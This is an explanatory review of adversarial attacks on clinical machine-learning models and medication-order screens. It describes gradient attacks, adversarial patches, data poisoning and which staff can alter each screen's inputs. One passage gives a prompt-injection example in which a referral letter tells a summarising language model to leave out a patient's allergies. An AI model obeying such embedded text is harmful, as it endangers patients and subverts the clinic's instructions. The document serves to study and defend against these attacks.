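# Adversarial Robustness of Clinical Machine-Learning Models and the Screening of Medication Orders

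## What is an adversarial attack on a clinical model?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to its inputs or training data that makes the model give a wrong answer. Clinical models take in medical data, such as an X-ray, a series of blood tests or a list of drugs, and return a diagnosis, a risk or a warning. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers despite such changes. The concept also applies to order screens, which are systems that check medication orders (a prescriber's instructions to give a patient a drug, with dose, route and frequency) and flag those a person should look at.

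Adversarial attacks predate the term. In the early 2000s, senders of junk e-mail were rewording their messages to get past spam filters, as described in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019). Current research goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a barely visible change to a photograph could make an accurate image-recognition network misclassify it, and called such inputs "adversarial examples".

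### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these models are classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a score f(x). The system raises a flag if f(x) is at least a threshold t. For an X-ray, the numbers are the brightness values of the pixels. *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) arranged each patient's electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital record of the patient, as a table with a row for each measurement and a column for each point in time. It then trained a network to predict from that table whether the patient would die in hospital. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to make the loss small. The loss is high when the score disagrees with the correct answer.

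The decision depends only on which side of the threshold the score falls. With a threshold of 0.5, patients who score 0.51 and 0.97 both get a flag, but a drop of 0.02 removes the flag only from the first. Sun and colleagues found that slightly altering a record could turn their model's prediction of death into one of survival, especially for patients near the threshold.

A perturbation is a change δ to the input, so that the model receives x + δ instead of x. An adversarial example is a perturbed input on which the model errs although the correct answer has not changed. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires only that a modified input cause a misclassification or other misbehaviour, not that the correct answer stay the same. That condition matters in medicine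 because changing a patient's data can change the correct answer. If someone alters the pixels of a skin photograph by amounts too small to see and a melanoma model switches from "malignant" to "benign", the model has made an error, because the lesion is the same. For records, Sun and colleagues describe a perturbation that adds hypertension and heart failure to the record of a patient who had neither. The altered record describes someone with cardiovascular disease, so a model that changes its prediction may be right. Similarly, a medication order with ten times the dose is a different order, and the screen should respond to it differently.

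There are several ways to measure the size of a perturbation, and two of them recur throughout the research:

- The largest single change, written ‖δ‖∞, is the biggest amount by which any one value moves.
- The number of values changed, written ‖δ‖₀, ignores how far each one moves.

The size of a perturbation can be measured by the number of values it changes or by its largest single change. In a record with 100 potassium readings, a clerk who types 1.4 where the laboratory reported 4.1 changes one value by 2.7. A badly calibrated analyser that adds 0.1 to every reading changes all 100 values, but the largest change is only 0.1. Image researchers usually limit the largest change, because the eye misses tiny differences spread over a whole picture. Sun and colleagues wanted few changes instead, because a perturbation spread over a whole record can easily make the patient appear to have new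 diseases. Their attack therefore penalises the sum of all absolute changes, which pushes most individual changes to exactly zero.

### Why small changes add up

The simplest classifier computes a weighted sum, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Suppose an attacker may change every input by at most e. The most effective choice is to raise each input that has a positive weight by e and lower each input that has a negative weight by e. Every input then contributes e times the size of its weight, and the score moves by

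e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With weights of size 0.5 and e = 0.02, changing one input by e moves the score by 0.01. Twenty such changes add up to 0.2. A record of 19 measurements taken every hour for 48 hours has 912 inputs, and changing them all moves the score by 9.12, even though each input still changes by only 0.02.

Many models convert the score to a probability with the logistic function, which turns a score of −3 into about 5%. Adding 0.2 to that score raises the probability to about 6%, and adding 9.12 raises it to 99.8%.

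Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, arguing that the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs even when the largest change to any single input stays the same. It also explains why random errors do so much less harm. If each of the 912 values is randomly raised or lowered by 0.02, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.3, a thirtieth of the worst case. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this contrast on handwritten digits. A classifier still got 51% of the digits right under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but it got none right under adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large.

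Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that their usual building blocks behave almost linearly over much of their range, because engineers chose them to be easy to train. As evidence, they attacked a digit-recognition network with a method that would be optimal against a linear model. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This result supports the idea that linearity is enough to cause the problem, though it does not rule out other causes.

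The sum also holds only if an attacker can access all 912 values and change each by a fraction. Much of a patient record can't be changed that way. A diagnosis code, for example, is either present or absent, so it can't be raised by 0.02. But adding one code with a weight of 0.5 moves the score by 0.5, as much as nudging 50 of the numerical inputs. For coded data, the number of values changed is therefore usually the more informative measure.

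### Finding a damaging change

In a network there is no single list of weights to consult. The attacker uses the gradient instead, written ∇ₓL(θ, x, y): for each input, how fast the loss L rises as that input increases, given the model's parameters θ and the correct answer y. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, supplies it cheaply. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step:

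x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack raises by e every input whose increase would raise the loss, and lowers by e every input whose increase would reduce it. This is the worst change within the limit for a linear classifier, but only an approximation for a network, because the gradient is computed at x and may point in a different direction a short distance away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in smaller portions and recalculates the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. With xᵏ for the input after k steps, a for the step size and Π for the projection, the rule is:

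xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + a · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵏ, y)) )

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the permitted distance of it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current input.
3. Move every value by a in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: replace the result with the nearest permitted input. Under a limit e on the largest change, any value that has strayed further than e from its original goes back to the limit.
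5. Repeat from the second step.

If a value starts at 0.50, with a limit of e = 0.02 and a step size of a = 0.005, four steps in the same direction bring it to 0.52. A fifth would bring it to 0.525, but the projection returns it to 0.52. Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 such steps with a limit of 0.02 against classifiers of eye, chest and skin images. Mądry and colleagues use separate symbols for the limit and the step size, but the formula printed by Finlayson and colleagues uses one symbol for both, so anyone repeating the attack should take the step size from their published code.

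The hard part of defining an attack on clinical data is choosing which inputs to permit. For an image, it can be enough to limit how much each pixel value may change, but a changed patient record should also satisfy a plausibility constraint, meaning that it must still look like one a real patient could have.

PGD is a demanding test, but it can miss adversarial examples, so withstanding it does not prove that a clinical model has none. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, more damaging points might exist, and their images were digits and small photographs.

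### What the attacker knows and what the attacker changes

An attacker needs access to the model's parameters to compute the gradient. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. White-box access is a strong assumption, which testers make to learn how the system performs in the worst case.

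Finlayson and colleagues tested white-box and black-box attacks on their medical classifiers. In the white-box attack, they computed the perturbation on the target model itself. In the black-box attack, they computed it on a separately trained model of the same design and passed the altered image to the target. This second attack would count as gray-box under the NIST definitions, because the attacker knows the target's design but not its parameters, which is more than a black-box attacker would know.

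Such attacks work because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. When Szegedy and colleagues tested altered images of digits across six models, between 2% and 87% fooled a model they were not made for, depending on the models involved. Keeping a clinical model's parameters secret may therefore help, but nobody can assume in advance how much.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker changes. An **evasion attack** alters the input to a finished model. Finlayson and colleagues describe a similar practice called upcoding, which needs no neural network. In upcoding, a provider picks the billing codes that bring the highest payment. Each code may be truthful on its own, but the combination yields an unusually large reimbursement. They suggest that upcoding is arguably already an adversarial attack on the algorithms that decide payment.

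**Data poisoning** happens earlier, during training. The attacker controls part of the training data, and the finished model then makes errors on inputs that nobody has altered. For example, a hospital might retrain a sepsis model every year on its own charts. Someone with access to those charts could change the recorded outcomes of some past patients, and the next year's model would learn a false association from them.

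**Prompt injection** is an attack on language models, which take in text and produce text. An application combines its designer's instructions to the model with text from elsewhere, such as a letter or a note. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits this combination of untrusted text with a more trusted party's prompt. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to summarise referral letters, and one letter contains a line telling the model to leave out the patient's allergies. If the summary omits them, the injection has succeeded. The attacker only needs a way to add text to a document, and can do this without gradients or access to the model.

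### Robustness to noise, missing data and a new hospital

"Robust" has many meanings in medical machine learning, and a claim that a model is robust may have nothing to do with attacks. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sorted 274 publications, found up to March 2023, into eight concepts of robustness.

| Concept | What varies | An example from the review |
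|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Measurement or processing of the input, usually by accident | Blur, brightness or compression of an image |
| Missing data | Part of the input is absent | A feature missing altogether |
| Label noise | The answers used in training are uncertain | Treatment decisions standing in for diagnoses |
| Imbalanced data | One outcome is much rarer than the others | 11% of COVID-19 patients died |
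| Feature extraction and selection | Which features the model uses, and how stable they are | Ultrasound features under different contrast settings |
| Model specification and learning | Choices made in building and training the model | Different training settings |
| External data and domain shift | Population, equipment or care setting | Another CT scanner, or emergency rather than planned admissions |
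| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters the input in order to change the prediction | Medical terms replaced in clinical notes |

The difference between noise and attack is partly mathematical. A noise test measures a model's average loss over changes that typically occur, while an adversarial test measures its highest loss over every change in a permitted set. Doing well on a noise test is weak evidence that a model will do well on an adversarial one. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to recognize digits using randomly perturbed images, the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, about as many as a network without such training. Conversely, a model that withstands any change of 0.02 per value may still fail when a whole laboratory panel is missing, or when another hospital records its drugs differently.

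In their review, Balendran and colleagues found studies of adversarial attacks only on deep-learning models, and most of these used images; only one publication dealt with clinical notes. This reflects what researchers chose to test and is no evidence that simpler models are safe, since the linear classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested also failed on adversarial digits. The review also undercounts work on attacks because it excluded papers whose only contribution was a new way to make adversarial examples. Balendran and colleagues say that adversarial examples do not occur in real clinical settings, because developers and testers are usually the ones who make them. This claim is too strong if upcoding counts as an attack.

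### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

In the literature on attacks, adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ: the average, over the training data, of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each training example, an attack such as PGD searches for the permitted change that does the most damage, and the training step then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered example. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, which mixed clean and attacked digits in equal parts, cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network's average confidence was still 81.4% when it made a mistake. Any protection gained this way applies to the kinds of changes the designer permitted during training and may not extend to others.

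The other meaning of "adversarial" comes from generative adversarial networks, in which two networks are trained against each other and one's gain is the other's loss. Typically, the first network produces artificial data and the second, the "adversary", is trained to distinguish them from real data. Training continues until the first can generate data with the same statistics as the training set. This process doesn't involve searching for small changes to a real patient's record that would make the finished system err.

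The distinction matters for order screens because Hogue, Chen and colleagues built one at the CHU Sainte-Justine hospital in Canada using GANomaly, a method from this second family. Its training was adversarial in that two networks competed. This training does not by itself protect the screen against altered inputs, and only a test with such inputs could show how much protection the screen has.

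## How do order screens work, and which inputs do they trust?

An order screen's weaknesses depend first on its inputs, because people can mislead it only through data it reads. Inputs vary widely: some screens compare a dose with past doses and ignore the patient's other drugs, while others check the other drugs and ignore past doses. A trusted input is one whose recorded value the software uses without checking it against a second source.

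### From order entry to the pharmacist

In a hospital with electronic ordering, someone enters the drug, dose, route and frequency for each medication order. King, Abraham and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning*, describe ready-made "order sentences" at the University of Illinois hospital, such as 10 mg of the blood-pressure drug amlodipine by mouth once a day. A clinician who wanted an unusual dose or schedule had to type it as text.

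The person who enters an order is often not the person who decided on it. Of the 5.8 million Illinois orders, physicians entered about 68%, pharmacists 11% and nurses nearly 10%. The pharmacists and nurses entered orders that physicians had given verbally, on paper or through a protocol. Students entered a small share, which a physician then had to approve.

Orders also tend to arrive in groups. In *Predicting inpatient pharmacy order interventions using provider action data*, Balestra, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a three-hospital academic system where clinicians submitted about five orders at a time. Some came from templates. Others were "reconciliations", which update a patient's medication list when care passes to another team and can carry an old mistake into a new order.

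Automated checks run when the clinician submits the order or soon afterwards. A warning may go to the prescriber, who can still change the order, or to the pharmacist. In the hospitals that Balestra and colleagues studied, pharmacists verified every order except those for dietary supplements, which the software approved. A pharmacist who joins the ward round knows more about the patient than one in the dispensary, who may have to rely on the dose, age, weight, kidney function and allergies in the record. A pharmacist who finds a problem contacts the prescriber.

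### Fixed rules

Most screens in use today apply fixed rules, according to Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*. A rule compares fields in the record with a stated limit. For example, if the patient takes drug A and kidney function is below a certain value, the screen warns about any dose above a certain amount. Anyone can read the rule and work out why a warning appeared.

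*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen from Seoul for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Its rules come largely from official Korean drug labelling. Of these, 44 cover the patient's age, weight, diagnosis, and kidney and liver function, and 1,129 cover pairs of drugs. A machine-learning classifier runs alongside the rules.

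A correct rule still gives a wrong answer when it receives wrong data. In pilot testing, the Seoul screen raised 667 alerts, and pharmacists judged 84 of them technically incorrect for reasons that included outdated laboratory results and miscalculated treatment durations. After the team revised nine rules and added six, all 88 alerts in the next round at the same hospital were technically correct. No attacker caused these errors, but one who made the software retrieve an outdated laboratory result would cause the same kind of failure.

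Some inputs are guesses, such as the reason a patient needs an anticoagulant. The Seoul software infers this reason because the right dose of several newer anticoagulants depends on it. If the record shows a recent clot in a vein, the software classifies the order as treatment of that clot. If not, and the order comes from orthopaedics around the time of an operation, it classifies the order as prevention. It assigns all remaining orders to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The inferred reason matched the one documented in the chart for 252 of 284 orders (88.7%). An error in a diagnosis code or department name can therefore change the dose limit and the result of the dose check, even when the order itself stays the same.

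A correct warning may also have no effect, because clinicians can override it. Jeong and colleagues cite an override rate of 73% for alerts from Korea's national checking system in large hospitals, and rates between 62% and 95% in other countries. Clinicians who see many pointless warnings stop reading them, and rule writers can do little about that except write fewer or narrower rules.

### Unusual doses, routes and frequencies

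A statistical screen needs no written limit. It compares a new order with past orders for the same drug and flags the rare ones. A simple version uses the z-score,

z = (d − m) / s,

where d is the ordered dose, m the average past dose and s the standard deviation, a measure of how widely past doses vary. Suppose past doses of a tablet average 500 mg with a standard deviation of 100 mg. An order for 600 mg has a z-score of 1 and looks ordinary. An order for 5,000 mg, perhaps a typing error, has a z-score of 45.

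Woods and colleagues (2014) and Santos and colleagues (2019) developed more elaborate methods of this kind. *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders* (Hogue, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes both as using the drug's name, dose, route and frequency to judge whether an order is statistically common. Santos and colleagues score each order by how central it is in a network of orders, so that isolated orders stand out. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* (2021) criticises their method for using only the dose and daily frequency. Because the method ignores age and weight, it does not flag a dose that is normal for most patients but far too high for a small one.

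These screens also rely on past orders being correct. If prescribers at a hospital have long used too low a dose of some drug, the correct dose may look like an outlier.

Commercial products draw on more of the record. MedAware, the best documented, searches patients' records and orders for unusual doses, overlapping drugs and orders that do not fit the patient's condition. In one hospital evaluation, it analysed 78,017 prescriptions and raised 282 alerts (0.4%). Prescribers changed or stopped 135 of the prescriptions. AHRQ PSNet's *Using a machine learning system to identify and prevent medication prescribing errors* summarises another evaluation, in which reviewers found 79.7% of MedAware's alerts clinically valid. The existing rule-based system would not have raised 68.2% of them. This is good evidence that outlier detection catches problems that nobody has written a rule for. But the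 report of the hospital evaluation does not describe how the software learns, so it is hard for an outsider to work out which fields to alter in a test.

### Unusual combinations of drugs

The screen at CHU Sainte-Justine, a mother-and-child hospital in Montréal, looks for drugs that are unusual given the patient's other drugs, even if the dose is normal. Hogue and colleagues reconstructed 1,063,173 pharmacological profiles from 2,846,502 medication orders placed from 2005 to 2018. Each profile lists all the drugs a patient was on at one time, with an average of nine or ten.

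The software turns each profile into a list of zeros and ones, with one position for every combination of drug and dosage form in the hospital's database. A 1 means the patient has an active order for that product. The training data contained 4,329 products, so nearly all positions in any list are 0.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The first version that Hogue and colleagues built passes the profile through a layer of only 64 nodes. This layer is too small to store every profile, so the network has to learn which drugs usually go together. It should rebuild common profiles well and unusual ones badly. The network scores how well each product fits the rest of the profile, and a prescribed drug with a poor score counts as atypical.

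GANomaly, the model that the hospital finally used, adds a second encoder and a competing network that pushes the rebuilt profiles to look real. An encoder E compresses the profile x into a short code c = E(x), a decoder D rebuilds the profile as x′ = D(c), and the second encoder E′ compresses the rebuilt version into c′ = E′(x′). The anomaly score of the whole profile is the distance between the two codes:

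score(x) = 0.8 · L1(c, c′) + 0.2 · L2(c, c′)

L1 is based on the absolute differences between the codes and L2 on the squared differences. If the network omits or adds something when it rebuilds the profile, the codes differ more and the score rises.

The team turned scores into flags with Otsu's method, which finds the threshold that best divides a set of values into two groups and needs no labels from pharmacists. They set a separate threshold for each patient population because scores varied between populations. The patient's department is therefore also an input, and the same profile can be flagged in one department but not in another.

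Between April and August 2020, 25 pharmacists tested the model on newly admitted patients. They rated each order as typical or atypical before seeing any prediction. A profile counted as atypical if it contained at least one atypical order. After exclusions, the study covered 12,471 orders and 1,356 profiles.

| | Pharmacist: atypical | Pharmacist: typical |
|---|---|---|
| Order flagged | 166 | 304 |
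| Order passed | 465 | 11,536 |
| Profile flagged | 195 | 201 |
| Profile passed | 66 | 894 |

Precision is the share of flagged orders that are problems, here 166 of 470, or 35%. Recall is the share of problem orders that the screen flags, here 166 of 631, or 26%. The model therefore missed almost three quarters of the orders that pharmacists found unusual. Overall agreement was still high because unusual orders are rare. GANomaly agreed with the pharmacists on 93.8% of orders, but a screen that never raised a flag would have agreed on 94.9%.

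The profile results look much better, with a precision of 49% and a recall of 75%, partly because the task is easier. A flag on a profile is correct if anything in the profile is unusual, and pharmacists rated 19% of profiles as atypical, compared with 5% of orders. A flagged order was seven times as likely to be atypical as a random order, but a flagged profile was only about two and a half times as likely to be atypical as a random profile. Profile flags are still useful for deciding which patients to review first, which is how pharmacists in the study's focus groups said they would use them. Agreement rose once pharmacists had seen the predictions, so the earlier ratings are the fairer test.

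The model's performance also varied by department. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.30 for orders overall but 0.13 in neonatal intensive care. More than half of the orders came from obstetrics and gynaecology. Some pharmacists said they might have rated orders by how appropriate they were rather than how usual, which may have lowered the model's scores.

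The most important fact about this model for robustness is that its input omits dose, route and frequency, which Hogue and colleagues left out because other methods already covered them. Two orders for the same tablet, one at the right dose and one at ten times that dose, produce the same list of zeros and ones and therefore the same score. The model cannot detect this error even without an attack, and adversarial training would not help, because the network never receives the dose. The model does receive the dosage form, and pharmacists found it useful for catching errors in the form.

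The network scores each drug in relation to the rest of the profile, so adding or stopping one order can change another drug's score even if that drug's own order stays the same. Hogue and colleagues did not measure the size of this effect. A robustness test of such a screen should therefore alter the surrounding orders as well as the one under review.

### Predicting which orders need intervention

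Supervised models learn from past orders with known outcomes. Hospitals usually take those outcomes from routine work, such as whether a pharmacist intervened or a clinician cancelled the order. The model then learns to predict interventions or cancellations, which is not quite the same as predicting mistakes.

Corny, Rajkumar and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning–based clinical decision support system to identify prescriptions*, tested a hybrid of rules and supervised learning that decides which prescriptions pharmacists should check first. Its inputs are the order and the patient's laboratory reports, demographics, medical history, allergies and physiological measurements. The review *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports a recall of 74% and a precision of 74%. For every 100 orders that needed a pharmacist, the system would flag 74, along with 26 that didn't need one. These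 figures are far better than those from Sainte-Justine, but the tasks were different. Corny and colleagues predicted interventions, while Hogue and colleagues looked for unusual orders without labels.

The Seoul screen combines rules with a classifier trained on 75,200 anticoagulant orders. If any rule fires, the order's risk is 1. Otherwise, the risk is the classifier's probability p(x). The classifier can therefore add a flag but can never cancel one that a rule has raised, which is sensible in a system that someone might try to fool. But both parts use the same record, so a false kidney result could keep a rule from firing and also lower the classifier's probability.

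In the internal validation, the Seoul system flagged 88 of 466 orders. Twelve of these needed intervention, and the pharmacists found none that the system had missed. Jeong and colleagues advise caution because the test periods were short and there were few problem orders. At two other hospitals, the system again had no known misses, but it flagged between 23% and 32% of anticoagulant orders, and flagging that many makes high recall easier to reach.

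King and colleagues used much less information about each patient. Their models were built on 5,804,192 orders from 2006 to 2011 and predicted whether a clinician would later "void" an order, using a function that removes orders entered by mistake. Clinicians voided 28,695 orders (0.5%), and earlier chart reviews had found that 60% to 80% of voided orders were true errors. The inputs were the order's contents, type and time, the type of clinician, and the patient's age, sex and race. They did not include medical history, laboratory values or other drugs.

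The best model, an ensemble of decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen problem order a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. But clinicians would later void only about 500 of every 100,000 orders. At a recall of 20%, the model would find about 100 of those and flag 900 other orders by mistake. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which roughly averages precision over all levels of recall, was only 0.065. King and colleagues considered this too weak for clinical practice, though good enough to pick out orders for a safety review.

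Their model's predictions can also depend heavily on who places an order. Clinicians voided 4% of students' orders and 1% of nurses'. Orders with no volume unit were also riskier, probably because someone had written them without an order sentence. These clues are useful for finding accidental errors but weak for detecting deliberate changes, because the account that placed the order and the format of a field provide little information about whether the drug is safe.

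Balestra and colleagues took this idea furthest. Their model's 17 inputs include how many patients the clinician dealt with in the past hour, how many workstations the clinician used, how many orders were urgent and how many were reconciliations, along with the type of clinician, the time of day and the drug's therapeutic class, such as antibiotics. None of the inputs describes the patient's condition or the dose. The reasoning is that busy and interrupted people make more mistakes.

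The data covered 181,407 orders over two weeks in July 2017. The team grouped orders that a clinician submitted together into batches, and 5.6% of batches needed a pharmacist's intervention. (The paper gives two totals for the batches, 36,585 and 38,966; only the smaller is consistent with the 5.6% figure.) The model's AUROC was 0.91 and its AUPR was 0.44. The team drew the test batches at random from the same two weeks as the training data, so the result does not show how well the model would perform a year later or at another hospital.

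The paper reports results at three thresholds, which show how much depends on that choice.

| Threshold | Problem batches flagged | Problem batches missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 312 | 2 | 3,241 | 99% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 242 | 72 | 606 | 77% | 29% |
| 0.83 | 130 | 184 | 120 | 41% | 52% |

Balestra and colleagues preferred the lowest threshold. They suggested that pharmacists could skip or postpone the 35% of batches below it, since only two of those 1,935 batches needed intervention. This would save a great deal of work, but a problem the model missed may then go straight to the patient, whereas a pharmacist could still catch it if the screen only added flags to a full review. Two errors in 1,935 is a low rate of accidental error, but it doesn't measure how often the model would fail if someone deliberately manipulated its inputs.

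### Language models that read the order and the chart

Language models are new to medication error detection. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) found 22 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, only one of which used a language model. Most of the others applied decision trees to structured data, and few tested their model at a second hospital.

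Language models are attractive for screening orders because they can process the text of the clinical note. In principle, a language model can use the sentence "stopped last week because of a rash", whereas a rule can use that information only if someone has also entered the reaction as an allergy. A language model can also give a written reason for flagging an order and propose an alternative.

Ong and colleagues tested this with 91 prescribing errors in 40 invented cases from 16 specialties. They adapted the errors from reports at their institution in Singapore. Each case consisted of a clinical note and a prescription, and they prompted the models to work through a series of questions about each drug, such as whether the patient had a reason to take it. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the order and the problem, proposed an acceptable action and posed no significant risk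 to the patient. The best of the five models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 51% accurate.

The team also tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents, here the hospital's drug monographs and dosing guidelines, and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Retrieval helped the other four models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy slipped to 49%. Retrieval also adds another trusted input, because anyone who edits those documents can influence the answer.

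Six pharmacists then reviewed cases with and without the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their accuracy was 46% without it and 61% with it. The difference between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the gain may be due to chance. The model alone found 52% of the errors that could cause serious harm, and pharmacists with the model found 66%. But the model seems to have made pharmacists less accurate on wrong doses, where their accuracy fell from 52% to 43%. This is the most worrying result in the study because dosing was the most common kind of problem in the cases.

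Language models look better on examination questions. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) introduces RxBench, a benchmark with 1,380 multiple-choice and 879 short-answer questions on 14 types of prescription error. It compares 18 language models with 27 pharmacists on a sample of 100 questions. On questions with one correct option, Grok-4 scored 94%, against 90% for the most senior pharmacists. On short-answer questions, which list no options, the best model's F1 score for naming the type of error was 0.487, while the pharmacist groups averaged between 0.24 and 0.32.

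These results do not show that the models outperform pharmacists at work. The pharmacists sat a closed-book examination, whereas those in Singapore could consult their hospital's guidelines, as they would at work. The questions came from textbooks, which state the relevant facts clearly and omit the irrelevant details found in a real chart. The gap between 94% and 0.487 is more informative, because an order screen has to find the problem without a list of options. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

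There is less evidence from actual care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned groups to work with or without a language-model aid. The aid advised on whole consultations, so it was broader than an order screen. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 outputs linked to its most serious alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the trial found no evidence of a difference in prescribing. The odds of correct antibiotic use with the aid were 0.86 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55), a range that includes both considerable benefit and considerable harm.

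### Who can change what a screen reads

In the review by Hêche and colleagues, the models for structured data used between 2 and 17 variables. With so few inputs, an attacker has little room to make the thousands of tiny changes that defeat image classifiers. Each field therefore matters more, and so does who can edit it.

Ordering staff can write to at least one input of almost every screen, because the order is itself an input. Who can write to the other inputs depends on the hospital. The third column below describes usual practice, and only its information on who enters orders comes from a study, by King and colleagues.

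| Type of screen | Fields it reads | Who can write to them | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, as in Jeong and colleagues | Drug, dose, frequency, duration and other drugs; age, weight, diagnoses, kidney and liver results | Ordering staff; ward staff who record weights; clinicians and coders who enter diagnoses; the laboratory | Any problem without a rule; facts that exist only in free text |
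| Dose statistics, as in Woods and Santos | Drug, dose, route and frequency (for Santos, mainly dose and frequency); past orders | Ordering staff, both now and in the past | Age, weight, diagnoses and other drugs |
| Profile anomaly detection, as in Hogue and colleagues | Drug and dosage form of every active order; department; past profiles | Ordering staff; staff who register admissions and transfers | Dose, route, frequency, diagnoses and laboratory results |
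| Hybrid of rules and classifier, as in Corny and colleagues | The order; laboratory reports, demographics, history, allergies and physiological data | Ordering staff; nurses and doctors who keep the chart; the laboratory; patients, through what they report | Facts that nobody has recorded |
| Classifier of order contents, as in King and colleagues | Drug, strength, route, frequency and units; order type and time; type of clinician; age, sex and race | Ordering staff; registration staff; the software, which logs the time and the user | Medical history, laboratory results and other drugs |
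| Classifier of clinician activity, as in Balestra and colleagues | Recent actions in the EHR; size and make-up of the batch; type of clinician; therapeutic class | Mostly the software, which logs what clinicians do | Dose, the specific drug and the patient's condition |
| Language model, as in Ong and colleagues | The whole prescription and the clinical note; drug guidelines, if it uses retrieval | Ordering staff; everyone who writes or pastes text into the notes; editors of the guidelines | Anything missing from the text it receives |

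## How easily are medical image classifiers fooled?

An attacker who has a copy of a medical image classifier can often make it misclassify almost every image, with changes that are hard or impossible to see. An attacker without a copy has to develop the attack on a substitute model, and success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real one. Most research on attacks against clinical models has used images, so most of the evidence for judging order screens comes from this work, although medication orders differ from X-rays in ways that change what an attack can do.

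### The 2018 experiments

Finlayson and colleagues first released their results in 2018. They built three classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. All three used ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. The team took a version pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on medical images.

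Besides PGD, with its limit of 0.02, the team used an adversarial patch, a small picture pasted visibly over part of the image. They optimised each patch over the whole training set, at many positions and angles, so that it would work on any image. As a control, they used patches made from real medical images, choosing those that the model most confidently assigned to the class they wanted it to predict.

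| Accuracy on | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

An accuracy of 0% on a yes-or-no question is much worse than guessing and means the attacker decides the answer. The classifiers' average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%, so a hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a specialist would have caught none of them.

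The natural patches did far less harm, so covering part of the picture does not explain the failures. But accuracy understates the harm they did. On chest X-rays, the natural patch left accuracy at 92.1% while the AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, barely better than chance. Accuracy probably stayed high because few of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung, so a model could answer "no" almost every time and usually be right. The high agreement figures from the order screen at CHU Sainte-Justine are misleading for the same reason.

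The two attacks also need different kinds of access. PGD requires the attacker to edit each digital image file. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead attach a patch to the camera lens, so that software would never record an unaltered image.

### Attacking a model without a copy of it

The black-box results depend on attacks transferring from one model to another. Finlayson and colleagues warned that medicine might be especially vulnerable to such transfer, because most successful systems fine-tune one of a few networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Their test could not show how much this reliance on a few networks matters, because their substitute model had the same design as the target.

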